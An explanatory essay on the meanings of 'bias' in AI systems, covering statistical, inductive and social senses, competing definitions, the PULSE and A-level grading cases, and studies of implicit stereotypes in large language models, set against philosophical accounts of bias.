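# Can AI systems be biased? What model bias means and how it relates to fairness and truth

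## What do people mean when they call an AI system biased?

People call an AI system biased when its output leans in one direction. For example, a program that ranks job applicants may put women below men with the same record, or a chatbot may answer political questions in a way that half its readers find slanted. Most of these systems are built with machine learning, in which a training procedure extracts patterns from a large collection of examples, called the training data, for use on new cases, rather than people writing the rules by hand. People who call a system biased usually mean that it is unfair, inaccurate, or both. But engineers and statisticians routinely use the word without implying a fault, and some disagreements about biased AI are between people who use the word differently.

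The neutral sense of "bias" is older than the moral one. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace the word to the Old French *biais*, a slant, and to the game of bowls, where it meant the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve. Statisticians later used it for a tendency to deviate from the true value. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum brought a moral sense of the word into the study of computer systems, calling a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others.

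### Four senses of the word

In a neural network, a bias is a number, and having one does not make the network prejudiced. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and then adds a constant called the bias term. For example, a simple spam filter might have a single unit whose input is the number of exclamation marks in a message, with a weight of 1 and a bias term of −3. The filter flags a message if the sum is above zero, so it flags messages with more than three exclamation marks. With a bias term of −5, it would flag only those with more than five. Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, trace the name to ADALINE, a single-layer network that Bernard Widrow developed in 1960.

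Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lets a learning system generalise beyond its training data. Show a learner the numbers 2, 4, 6 and ask for the next one. Most people answer 8, but the rule 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3) fits the same three numbers and gives 14, and there are infinitely many other rules that fit. The data cannot choose between them, so something else has to, such as a preference for simple rules. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument in 1980, and Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, cite it to explain to lawyers why nobody can build a useful AI system with no bias of any kind. (The functional account of bias, due to the philosophers Gabbrielle Johnson and Louise Antony, starts from the same observation.)

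Statistical bias is the difference between an estimator's average result and the true value, where an estimator is any procedure that produces an estimate:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

The E stands for "expected value", the average over many repetitions. Suppose a person who weighs 70 kg steps on a bathroom scale four times and reads 71.8, 72.1, 72.3 and 71.8. The average is 72, so the scale's estimated bias is 72 − 70 = 2 kg. The readings also vary by a few hundred grams around that average, which is random error. Averaging more weighings reduces the random error but doesn't remove the bias, which is systematic, meaning that it recurs in the same direction every time. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction between systematic distortion and random error in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the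 US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An unbiased instrument is not always the better one. A scale that reads anywhere from 60 to 80 kg and averages exactly 70 has no statistical bias, but for a single weighing most people would prefer the scale that is reliably 2 kg heavy.

The public debate is mostly about social bias, meaning skew in how a system treats or portrays people according to their social group, usually with the implication that the skew is wrong. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on the systems behind chatbots, gives the example of language-identification software that labelled phrases in African-American English, like "he woke af", as not English more often than equivalent phrases in standard American English. The errors fell mainly on speakers of African-American English, who could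 reasonably object if a program discarded their posts as foreign.

A system can be biased in one of these senses and not in another, and knowing that it leans a certain way is often not enough to tell which sense applies. Emory and Grossman imagine a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who slips it into a game cheats the other players, but students who make an identical die cheat nobody if their teacher has promised the whole class a better grade for rolling sixes by any method.

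### What a skew is measured from

"Skew" can describe any lean away from a reference standard, which is whatever the output is compared with. Calling an output skewed doesn't imply that the lean is wrong. The standard is obvious for the bathroom scale, since there is a true weight, but it is not at all obvious for most of what AI systems now produce.

Suppose someone asks an image generator, a system that turns written descriptions into pictures, for 100 pictures of a nurse, and 95 of them show women. One comparison is with real nurses. Women made up 87.8% of the 3.5 million registered nurses in the United States in 2024, according to Data USA's *Registered nurses*. The worldwide figure is 85%, according to the World Health Organization's 2025 report on nursing, as reported by The Week (2025). Another comparison is with parity, 50 women and 50 men. A third is with the share of women among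 nurses in the generator's training pictures. The 97% in the table below is an assumed figure, chosen to show how this comparison works.

| Reference standard | Women per 100 | Skew of the generator, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| US registered nurses, 2024 | 87.8 | +7.2 |
| Nurses worldwide | 85 | +10 |
| Parity | 50 | +45 |
| Training data (assumed figure) | 97 | −2 |

The pictures are the same in every row, but someone who cares about parity sees a very large skew towards women, someone who compares them with the US workforce sees a modest one, and an engineer who compares them with the assumed training data sees a small skew towards men. The workforce figure also depends on which nurses are counted, and a generator with users in many countries has no obvious population to compare against.

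The standards also differ in kind. The workforce shares are descriptive standards, based on how the world is. People usually propose parity as an ideal standard for how pictures of nurses ought to look, not as a claim that half of all nurses are men. The training-data share describes the pictures the developers collected, which may match neither the world nor anyone's ideal.

Whether an error counts as systematic or random also depends on the standard. If the 100 pictures are treated as independent draws, a generator whose long-run share of women was exactly 87.8% would show 95 or more women in only about 1.3% of batches, so this batch is fair evidence of a systematic skew away from the US workforce. But if the standard is 97%, a generator that matched it in the long run would show 95 or fewer women nearly one time in five, so the shortfall of two women is probably noise.

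Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, say that "biased" implies "relative to" something, and that people who use the word seldom say what. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, build on the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm. They ask anyone who alleges bias to state which standard the system violates and whether the violation is bad in that setting. The two questions are separate. It is a fact that 95 is more than 87.8, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a picture library should match the hospital payroll.

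### Three published definitions

Official bodies and researchers define "bias" differently. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) is a technical report from the two main international standards organisations. Singapore adopted its text unchanged as a national reference in 2026, according to the catalogue entry for Singapore Standards' *TR ISO/IEC TR 24027:2026* (2026). The report's definition appears below with those from NIST and the language-model survey.

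| Source | Wording | Is bias wrong by definition? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others | No |
| NIST | "an effect that deprives a statistical result of representativeness by systematically distorting it" | Inaccurate by definition, but not unfair |
| Gallegos and colleagues | "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" that come from "historical and structural power asymmetries" | Yes: the definition includes harm |

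Under the ISO/IEC definition, a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs is biased because it treats some objects differently from others. ISO/IEC write that classification cannot work without bias, since a program that treated everything alike would put everything in one class. To express disapproval, they call a bias "unwanted" or use the word "unfairness", which they reserve for effects on people. In one of their examples, a university hires qualified people in a far higher proportion than their share of the population, which is biased but can be fair. In another, a policy of rejecting every candidate is unbiased, but qualified applicants would still find it unfair.

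NIST's definition treats bias as a fault of accuracy, since a distorted result is a wrong one. NIST adds that this statistical view does not cover all the risks, and it also considers the courts' tests for discrimination and the habits of mind of the people who build and use the systems. A few lines earlier, it calls some AI bias "purposeful and beneficial" and gives online shopping recommendations as the example. That is hard to reconcile with a definition based on distortion. The most likely explanation is that the document uses "bias" in more than one sense.

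Gallegos and colleagues treat wrongness as part of the meaning of bias. They call social bias a "subjective and normative" term, one that expresses a value judgement, and their definition covers stereotyping, derogatory language and discrimination, each of which they describe as a form of mistreatment. Their requirement about power can exclude cases that the ISO/IEC definition includes. For example, a résumé screener that marks down applicants whose surnames come late in the alphabet is biased by the ISO/IEC definition, because it treats people systematically differently. It probably does not show social bias as Gallegos and colleagues define it, because the difference in treatment does not stem from a history of domination.

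Whether the nurse pictures are biased also depends on the definition. They meet the ISO/IEC definition because the generator repeatedly depicts women and men unequally. Under NIST's statistical definition, one first has to say what the pictures are supposed to represent. Gallegos and colleagues would ask whether the pictures reinforce a stereotype about women and caring work, which counting pictures alone can't settle.

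Lindloff and Siegert argue that much of the trouble would go away if people stopped using "bias" to mean discrimination. Every classifier discriminates between things. Nobody objects when a program tells cucumbers from apples by length and colour, because those features are relevant to the task. On their view, discrimination in the bad sense means distinguishing by irrelevant features, as when a hiring program selects by gender. It follows that treating people differently can be fair. Ghosh and Wilson's example of a model that offers flu vaccine to the old before the young fits this view, since the model favours one age group for a good reason.

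Lindloff and Siegert also offer a thought experiment to show that a model can be free of bias and still discriminate. A developer gathers data on every child in the world, so that no group is over- or under-represented, and uses the resulting model to design one curriculum for all of them. They expect most people to call this biased against disabled children, but say that the real fault is discrimination. However, a prediction that is right on average over all children can still be too high for disabled children, which makes it statistically biased for that group. The example may therefore show only that calling a model "unbiased" requires specifying a population as well as a true value.

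Emory and Grossman, by contrast, hold that all discriminatory bias is also statistical bias. That seems too strong. A letting program that follows a landlord's instruction to turn away one ethnic group discriminates, but it has no estimation error because it estimates nothing. The separation that Lindloff and Siegert want is therefore worth keeping, even if their own example is not the best support for it. It still requires a standard, because someone has to say which features are relevant, and the dispute in the nurse case is entirely about that.

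### Whether researchers have become clearer

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and found that researchers used the word inconsistently. The survey included only papers on social bias, so technical senses of the word don't explain the inconsistency. Researchers used "racial bias" to describe a model that placed names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words, a program that scored the emotion of a sentence differently when the name in it changed, and a filter that rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The filter penalises people for how they write, while the other two examples concern how a system handles text about them.

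Blodgett and colleagues then compared why each paper said bias mattered with what it measured. About 16% of the papers gave only a vague reason or none, and 32% had no apparent ethical motive and were often motivated by performance instead. The mismatch was worst for unfair allocation, where a system distributes jobs or credit unequally. Thirty papers gave this as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues recommended that researchers state what behaviour is harmful, to whom, in what way and why.

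Few have done so. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers from ten years of leading AI conferences and found that 155 of them, or 82%, gave no working definition of bias. Only three papers defined the term with explicit reference to the 2020 survey. The 82% includes papers that used a formula, because Ghosh and Wilson do not count a formula as a definition. Of the 155 papers, 61 offered examples and the rest relied on a purely mathematical measure. A formula is precise, but it can set a standard without justifying it. For example, one formula they quote scores a set of images by the difference between the number of men and the number of women, divided to put it on a common scale. If the divisor is the total number of pictures, the nurse set scores (95 − 5)/100 = 0.9, and only an even split scores zero. Anyone who uses that measure has therefore adopted parity as the standard, and failing to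 give a reason for that choice is a more serious gap than failing to define bias in words.

Newer work on cultural bias has a similar weakness. In *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, Bhandari (2025) reviewed 20 papers from 2025 on cultural bias in language technology and concluded that this literature fails to define bias accurately, although some of the papers give a concrete definition. The sample is small and covers only one topic. The papers that do define bias define it differently. One group of researchers defines it as lower accuracy on non-Western material, and another as a medical model's tendency to recommend Western treatments and leave out African traditional ones.

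Some recent authors do name a reference standard. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in language models, defines bias as a systematic deviation from a reference distribution of "intended, justified, or normatively fair responses". This is a clear improvement on an unexplained score, but the three adjectives can describe three different distributions. A developer might intend the nurse pictures to match the training data, a statistician might think only the workforce share is justified, and a campaigner might consider only parity fair.

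## Can something without beliefs or intentions be biased?

None of the three published definitions requires a biased system to believe or want anything. Many people who work on machine learning think that can't be right. In everyday speech, a biased referee favours a team, and a formula can't favour anybody. They argue that algorithms are mathematics and mathematics is neutral, so calling an algorithm biased is a category mistake, because it ascribes a property that things of that kind can't have, like calling a number greedy. On this view, if a hiring program turns away women, either the people who built it were prejudiced or the examples they trained it on were lopsided. The objection also reflects a practical worry that talk of biased algorithms may let the people responsible escape blame, since nobody can sue or dismiss an equation.

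### The LeCun–Gebru exchange

In June 2020, researchers argued about this in public, over PULSE, a Duke University tool that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. A Twitter user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it returned a white man's face. Because the lost detail cannot be recovered, PULSE uses an image generator to invent a new face that would look like the blurred picture if pixelated, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Many different faces would match, so the blurred picture alone cannot determine which one PULSE produces.

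Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, attributed the bias to the training data, writing, "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." The generator had learned mostly from photographs of white people, and he predicted that exactly the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

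LeCun answered that he had never said "only". In tweets that The Gradient collected, he listed five causes of social bias in these systems: the data, the features (the properties of each example that the system uses), the architecture of the model, the objective function (the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes) and how people deploy the system. But he held that data was now the primary cause, because modern networks learn their features from raw inputs, whereas engineers used to choose them by hand. His view was therefore milder than the slogan people remember, and it does not support the claim that only people or data can be biased.

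LeCun was largely right about PULSE. The Duke team added a note to their paper saying that the generator produced white faces much more often than faces of people of colour. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020), they cited a study in which 72.6% of generated faces were white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that when they retrained the system on more diverse pictures, it got the person's race right in 79% to 90% of cases. Changing the data alone had a large effect, though it did not eliminate the errors.

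### Stinson's reply

The philosopher Catherine Stinson, in *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022), distinguishes three meanings of "algorithm". The narrowest is a bare piece of logic or arithmetic, such as the operation "exclusive or", and people who object that algorithms can't be biased are right about these. The broadest is an entire automated system and its surroundings, which can obviously be biased. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill in the US Congress, uses the word in this broad sense, since its text covers automated decision systems such as those that police forces use to recognise faces. Stinson uses a meaning between the two, which she takes from an engineering standard: a finite set of well-defined rules for solving a particular problem. In this sense, the same algorithm can be harmless for one task and unfair for another.

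Stinson's simplest case is alphabetical order. Conference organisers who split a registration queue by surname treat everyone alike, as long as the queues move at the same speed. The same rule is unfair when something is scarce and the people at the end of the list miss out. Using US census data, Stinson calculated that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. Leaving those names until last would therefore affect Asian or Pacific Islander people at about nine times the rate of white people.

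Something like this happened in Toronto in the 2020–21 school year, when school boards assigned children to online classes alphabetically and then could not hire teachers fast enough. The classes at the end of the alphabet got teachers last, and children whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Stinson contrasts this with a university exam she supervised, where alphabetical seating put about 80 students with Z surnames, all but one of them Asian, in one hall. That hall had the same desks, lighting and paper as the others, so the sorting disadvantaged nobody.

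The children's surnames in the Toronto data were correct, so the school boards could not have fixed the outcome by correcting the data. They could easily have changed the rule, for example by drawing lots to decide which classes got teachers first.

A critic could object that Stinson's conclusion follows only from her definition, since she counts the task as part of the algorithm, and that the alphabet itself is still unbiased. This objection has some merit, but complaints about biased algorithms are about rules that someone has put to a use, so defending pure mathematics doesn't answer them.

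Stinson also argues that finding where a bias entered does not tell us who, if anyone, is responsible for it. A bias can enter when people choose the problem, collect the data, design the algorithm, build the model or use it. She borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. Stinson finds it hard to say whether the Toronto boards should have foreseen the delay. But she calls two researchers negligent for trying to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces, because the history of such attempts is well known.

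Calling the Toronto rule biased does not excuse the boards. They may still have been at fault, and they can see what to change.

### The 2020 A-level grades

The UK cancelled its A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Teachers had already graded their students on mock exams, but those grades are usually a little higher than final results, so officials used an algorithm to adjust them to be consistent with earlier years' results. On average, students at fee-paying schools received higher grades and students at state schools in poor neighbourhoods received lower ones. Some students dropped from an A*, the top grade, to a C and lost places at elite universities. After days of protest, officials reversed the decision.

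Stinson blames the model's use of each school's past results. If no student at a school had ever earned an A*, the model could not predict one for anybody there. Likewise, if 5% of a school's students had failed in the past and 40 were due a grade this year, the two students the school ranked lowest would fail, however good their own work was.

Every school's record was in the data, and Stinson thinks standardised exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' grades. She also accepts that adjusting for a school whose teachers have tended to mark generously is reasonable. But she objects to judging individual students by their school's record. An A-level grade is supposed to measure what one person has achieved, and this model tied it closely to what other people had achieved in earlier years.

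The old results probably reflected unequal schooling, so someone could still blame the data. But students had actually received those results, and correcting them would have meant falsifying the record. It would have been simpler to stop using a school's past results to limit the grade its best student could get.

### Accurate records and an unequal result

The choice of objective function can favour a majority even when every record is correct and nobody is missing from the data. Suppose a program has to pick one desk height for an office of 100 people. Ninety of them work best at 70 cm, and ten, who use wheelchairs, work best at 80 cm. The program has everyone's correct measurement. What it picks depends on which error it minimises:

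| What the program minimises | Desk height | Error for each of the 90 | Error for each of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 70 cm | 0 cm | 10 cm |
| Average squared error | 71 cm | 1 cm | 9 cm |
| Largest error for anyone | 75 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm |

In the first row, the minority has no effect on the desk height. Raising the desk by 1 cm would help ten people and hurt ninety, so the average error would go up. The second row gives the ordinary mean, (90 × 70 + 10 × 80)/100 = 71. Squaring gives large errors more weight, which moves the desk slightly towards the height that suits the ten. Only the third row treats the groups equally, by giving everyone a desk that is 5 cm off. People can disagree about whether that is better, but the records are the same in every row, so the data cannot cause the difference between them.

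Stinson argues that maximising average accuracy, which engineers often take for granted as the goal, tends to produce whatever works for most people, and people with disabilities and other minorities are often far from the middle of the range. During the 2020 exchange, the researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi similarly argued that a system trained on the entire American population would turn almost everyone white if it minimised squared error, and might produce more Black faces if it minimised the plain average error. He was right that the choice matters, but its effect does not always go in the direction he guessed, since minimising squared error serves the minority slightly better in the desk example.

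LeCun's preferred remedy was to show the system equal numbers of examples from each category during training. That would work in the office example, because if the ten wheelchair users counted for as much as the other ninety, the average squared error would be lowest at 75 cm. But another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, pointed out in a reply that The Gradient also reproduced that this is an algorithmic choice too. The remedy works by making an accurate description of the office less accurate.

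The example assumes that the program can order only one desk height. A program that could order two heights would suit everybody, and a large neural network with enough examples of both groups can often do something similar. LeCun's view is therefore more plausible for flexible modern systems than for simple ones. It still fails when the system lacks the information needed to tell the groups apart or has too few examples of one of them.

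It also fails when a system's own decisions produce its data. Many recommendation services suggest what similar users have liked, so they cannot suggest a new film that nobody has rated, and each suggestion of a popular film brings in more ratings for it. Stinson cites studies in which recommendation algorithms gave results more skewed than the data they had learned from. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models can form new biases by trying options and adjusting to what happens. For example, a hiring program might try one worker from each of two equally able groups, and never hire from the second group again because that worker happened to do badly. The program would then have a lasting bias against the group that no earlier data contained, and it would never collect the evidence that would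 correct it.

### Preexisting, technical and emergent bias

The idea that a system can be biased without anyone intending it dates back to at least 1996. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition from that year requires systematic and unfair discrimination, but not a prejudiced designer.

"Bias in Computer Systems," a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, sorts biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the system's designers. It usually predates the system and may be unconscious. Technical bias comes from the technology, as when a screen is too small to show every option, or from the way designers translate a messy idea into exact rules. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, often because they differ from the users the designers had in mind, as when people who cannot read have to follow written instructions.

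Stinson calls the division of bias into preexisting, technical and emergent a good starting point but too coarse. Her counterexample is Street Bump, a smartphone app that detects bumps during car journeys and reports their locations so that a city can decide which roads to repair. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they sent more reports. One could call this bias preexisting because the inequality predated the app, technical because the app works only on certain phones, or emergent because the designers had expected users with different resources.

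This is a problem only if every case has to fit a single category. The bias in Street Bump may have had three causes, and someone checking a new system could still look for each of them. Stinson's list of stages is more helpful than the typology for deciding what to fix, because it places the fault in data collection. The city could send its own vehicles to the streets that the app was missing. So LeCun's advice to fix the data is right in some cases.

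### One bias in three evaluators

The objector may still insist that the real bias we condemn in people is a state of mind. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, tests this with a story about Mary, who applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. Mr. T, who has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought, rejects her. So does Ms. O, who sincerely supports equality but thinks Mary seems less suitable, for reasons she never spells out and could not defend. The third rejection comes from MatGPT, a computer program trained on records of which past students went on to successful careers.

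All three go from the information that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable. Mr. T does so through a belief, and Ms. O through an unconscious association between women and being bad at mathematics. MatGPT has only a measure of how closely an applicant resembles the successful students in its records, most of whom were men.

A small calculation shows how a similarity measure can do this. Suppose the program compares each applicant with ten past successes on two features, grades and sex. All ten had top grades, and nine were men. A man with top grades matches on 10 + 9 = 19 of the 20 comparisons. Mary has the same grades and matches on 10 + 1 = 11. Nobody wrote a rule about women, and every entry in the records is true. (Deleting the column for sex may not help if other columns stand in for it.)

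Most people would call Ms. O biased even though she doesn't believe that women are worse at mathematics. If they are right, a prejudiced belief isn't necessary for bias, so MatGPT's lack of one doesn't show that it is unbiased. This fits Johnson's functional account, on which a bias is whatever plays a certain role in getting from evidence to a conclusion.

The objector can reply that an association is still something in a mind, and a column of similarity scores is not. Johnson's wording gives this some support, because she describes social bias as a "mental entity" that takes mental states as inputs, a description that fits MatGPT awkwardly. The objector still has to explain why the difference matters to the charge of bias. It clearly matters for blame and for what to do next. Someone could argue with Mr. T or point out the pattern to Ms. O, while MatGPT needs different records or a different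 measure. But Mary's application gets the same treatment in each case, for the same irrelevant reason.

### What language models add

MatGPT only sorts applications. A chatbot seems more like Ms. O because it can also profess principles. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same gap between what a model says when asked directly and what it does otherwise.

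They started with the standard tests, and GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, did well. One test asks questions that can't be answered from the information supplied, such as which of two people failed to work hard enough to keep a job. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

Next they adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words with social groups. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so Bai and colleagues gave the models a list of words and told them to write one of two labels after each. In one example GPT-4 had to assign 14 school subjects to "boy" or "girl". Five of the seven words that went to "girl" were humanities, and five of the seven that went to "boy" were sciences. The score adds the two stereotypical shares and subtracts 1:

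5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A perfect match with the stereotype scores 1, an even split scores 0 and a perfect reversal scores −1. GPT-4 scored 1 when it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

Word associations might not matter much if they never affected decisions, so the researchers also tested the models' decisions. For example, a model had to write short profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, and then suggest which of them should lead a workshop on management and which a workshop on weddings. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend Black candidates for secretarial jobs and white candidates for executive ones. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes and biased decisions for 19, though the decisions were less skewed than the associations.

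GPT-4 was much less biased when the researchers described only one person and asked for a yes or no. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. Different prompts seem to have brought out different tendencies in the model, so a developer who ran only the yes-or-no version could have concluded that there was little to worry about.

The word test needs careful interpretation, because a person who had to write "Ben" or "Julia" after each of 14 words, with no option to decline and nothing else to go on, might use the stereotype as the obvious way to solve the puzzle without endorsing it. The decision test is harder to explain away, because the output is a recommendation about who should do what. Bai and colleagues also found that in GPT-4, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by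 about 2.7. But they measured this by putting both tasks in the same prompt, one after the other, so the model's word pairings were already in its context when it made the decision and may have influenced it.

Later work has repeated the word test. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average score of 0.38 across medical topics, with 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 for a much smaller model. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) used 15 of the stereotypes to compare models with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering).

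| Model family | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not account for all of that drop. The Claude row compares one model with itself. Apsel and Jones then ran the test with words that have nothing to do with social groups. "Cause" and "restore" are both neutral words, but people tend to write about causing damage and restoring peace, and the models paired "cause" with unpleasant words and "restore" with pleasant ones. Reasoning did not reduce those associations. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values that developers had trained into the models, which cover stereotypes about people but not the words that usually appear with "cause". They add that the models may only have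 become better at this particular test.

Resnik (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that harmful biases are an inevitable consequence of how these systems are designed. The drop for Claude shows that developers can greatly reduce at least one measured bias without abandoning the design, although a score of 0.18 is not zero.

### Written reasons and beliefs

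A model's biases might be visible in the reasoning it writes out. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looks for them there, using five small open models and 58,492 questions covering 11 kinds of bias. The paper uses "thoughts" to mean the steps a model writes before its answer. In an example similar to the paper's, two people of different races go to a restaurant, the restaurant blows up, and the model has to say who did it. A model that writes that one race is always violent has a biased thought, and if it then names the person of that race, it also has a biased answer.

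Biased thoughts and biased answers were only moderately related. The correlation between them, which would be 1 if they always went together and 0 if they were unrelated, was below 0.6 for every model and every kind of bias. For age, nationality and social class, it was between about 0.3 and 0.56. Rajwal and colleagues conclude that, unlike people, models with biased decisions do not always have biased thoughts.

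The measurements are too rough to support such a strong conclusion. Every wrong answer was counted as biased, including answers that went against the stereotype and answers of "not enough information" when the text did identify the culprit. Another language model labeled which thoughts were biased, and some of its labels will have been wrong. Both kinds of error would tend to make the correlation look weaker than it is. The contrast with people is also doubtful, since the study tested no people and Ms. O is a person whose decisions are worse than her stated reasons.

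In another of their experiments, putting unbiased reasoning from the same model into the prompt generally improved the answers, while biased reasoning made them worse. The written steps can therefore influence the answer, but they are not a reliable record of everything that does. An auditor who found nothing objectionable in them would still have to check the answers.

These results don't settle whether the models believe the stereotypes. On one philosophical view, to believe something is to be disposed to speak and act as if it were true. GPT-4 rejects the stereotype in one kind of prompt and follows it in another, so on that view there may be no clear answer to whether it believes the stereotype, just as there may be none for Ms. O. On a rival view, a belief is an inner state that represents something as true, and tests of a model's outputs cannot show whether the model has one. Bai and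 colleagues warn that measuring an association indirectly does not reveal any conscious or unconscious state, in a model or in a person.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) looked inside some models and found that those trained to follow human values often fail to represent race internally, which leads to stereotyped outputs. If this is right, a model may pair "black" with "awful" partly because it does not represent the word as one that could refer to people. It would then be misleading to picture the model as concealing a racist opinion. It would be more like MatGPT than like Mr. T, and training it only to avoid offensive statements could leave the problem in place or make it worse.

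## Is bias a departure from a norm or a way of settling open questions?

If Ms. O and MatGPT are both biased although neither holds a prejudiced belief, their bias must be something else. Thomas Kelly argues that biased people and things systematically depart from a norm. Gabbrielle Johnson and Louise Antony argue that a bias is whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open. These accounts differ on what an accusation of bias means. For Kelly, calling someone biased usually means that they have done something wrong, but for Johnson and Antony, nobody could learn anything without biases.

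### Deviation from a standard

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) predates Kelly's definition and defines bias more simply, as deviation from a standard, with no criticism implied. An estimate that misses the true value has a statistical bias, a judgement that departs from a moral norm has a moral bias, and a program that uses information the law forbids has a legal bias.

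Under this definition, one system can be biased relative to one norm and unbiased relative to another. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car that learns only from driving in Pittsburgh. It may match Pittsburgh's habits perfectly, but it is biased relative to the United States as a whole, where its makers want to sell it. Danks and London also describe an autonomous weapon with a module that stops it from firing near protected historical sites. The module keeps the weapon's decisions within a moral norm by making them deviate from those of a neutral algorithm.

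A deviation from one standard can also suggest a deviation from another, but it doesn't prove one. In the US figures that Danks and London cite, women were 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are roughly equally far from women's share of the population. Danks and London think the engineering figure gives more reason to suspect unfairness, because employers have a history of discriminating against women and not against men. They add that something unfair could also be keeping men out of speech pathology, and that the percentages can't show whether it is.

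Waters and Honenberger object that the definition is far too broad. Every crime deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, so every crime would be a bias. An athlete's failure at a tryout that only 2% of entrants pass would also be a bias.

Requiring the deviation to be systematic helps a little, since it excludes a single burglary. But a man who burgles a house every Friday breaks the law systematically, and people wouldn't call him biased. If he burgled only the homes of immigrants, "biased" would start to fit.

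### Kelly's account

In his 2022 book *Bias*, Kelly says that bias involves a "systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". A review in Public Discourse (2023) illustrates this with a criminal court, which ought to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Poor evidence and honest mistakes will sometimes make it fail, but the court is biased only if its failures follow a pattern, as they would if a judge assumed that defendants of one race were probably guilty.

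The norm has to be genuine, meaning that people ought to follow it. It can be a moral norm, a practical one or a norm of good reasoning, such as believing what the evidence supports. Suppose a landlord tells his letting agents to refuse an ethnic group, and one agent lets flats to them anyway. The agents who obey him are biased, but she isn't, even though she regularly breaks his rule, because nobody ought to follow it.

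Which norms apply depends on a person's role. A judge who is convinced of the defendant's guilt before the trial is biased, but a witness who is convinced because she saw the crime is not. The reviewer also imagines a mother who can save only one of two drowning children and lets her own daughter drown because the other child has better prospects. Most people would find her impartiality appalling, although they would expect it from a lifeguard. By the same reasoning, a shop's chatbot may break no norm by recommending the shop's own products, provided customers know whose chatbot it is. A chatbot on a price-comparison site would break one by favoring the same products.

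Kelly also distinguishes biased processes from biased outcomes. A pollster who interviews 1,000 people in one small Californian city has used a biased process, even if the city happens to mirror the whole country and the poll is accurate. Conversely, a random process can produce a lopsided result by chance.

The definition above fits what Kelly calls the pejorative sense of "bias", in which the word is a criticism. He also recognises a non-pejorative sense. A bent coin that lands on heads 60% of the time departs from a standard, the even odds of a fair coin, but the person who bent it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Even bias in the pejorative sense is sometimes the right choice. If terrorists threaten to kill a referee's family unless he fixes a match, he ought to obey, even though doing so makes him a biased referee.

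Kelly's account also explains why people so often accuse each other of bias. Two people with opposite political views will each judge the other by their own norms, so each will see the other as departing from those norms, even if they are equally well informed. Johnson points out that this would also explain the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. People find that their own opinions fit their own norms well, then apply the same norms to everyone else and find departures. The reviewer, who opposes abortion, remembers a pro-choice colleague asking how he could teach the subject fairly. When he asked whether a pro-choice professor wouldn't have the same difficulty, she said that was different.

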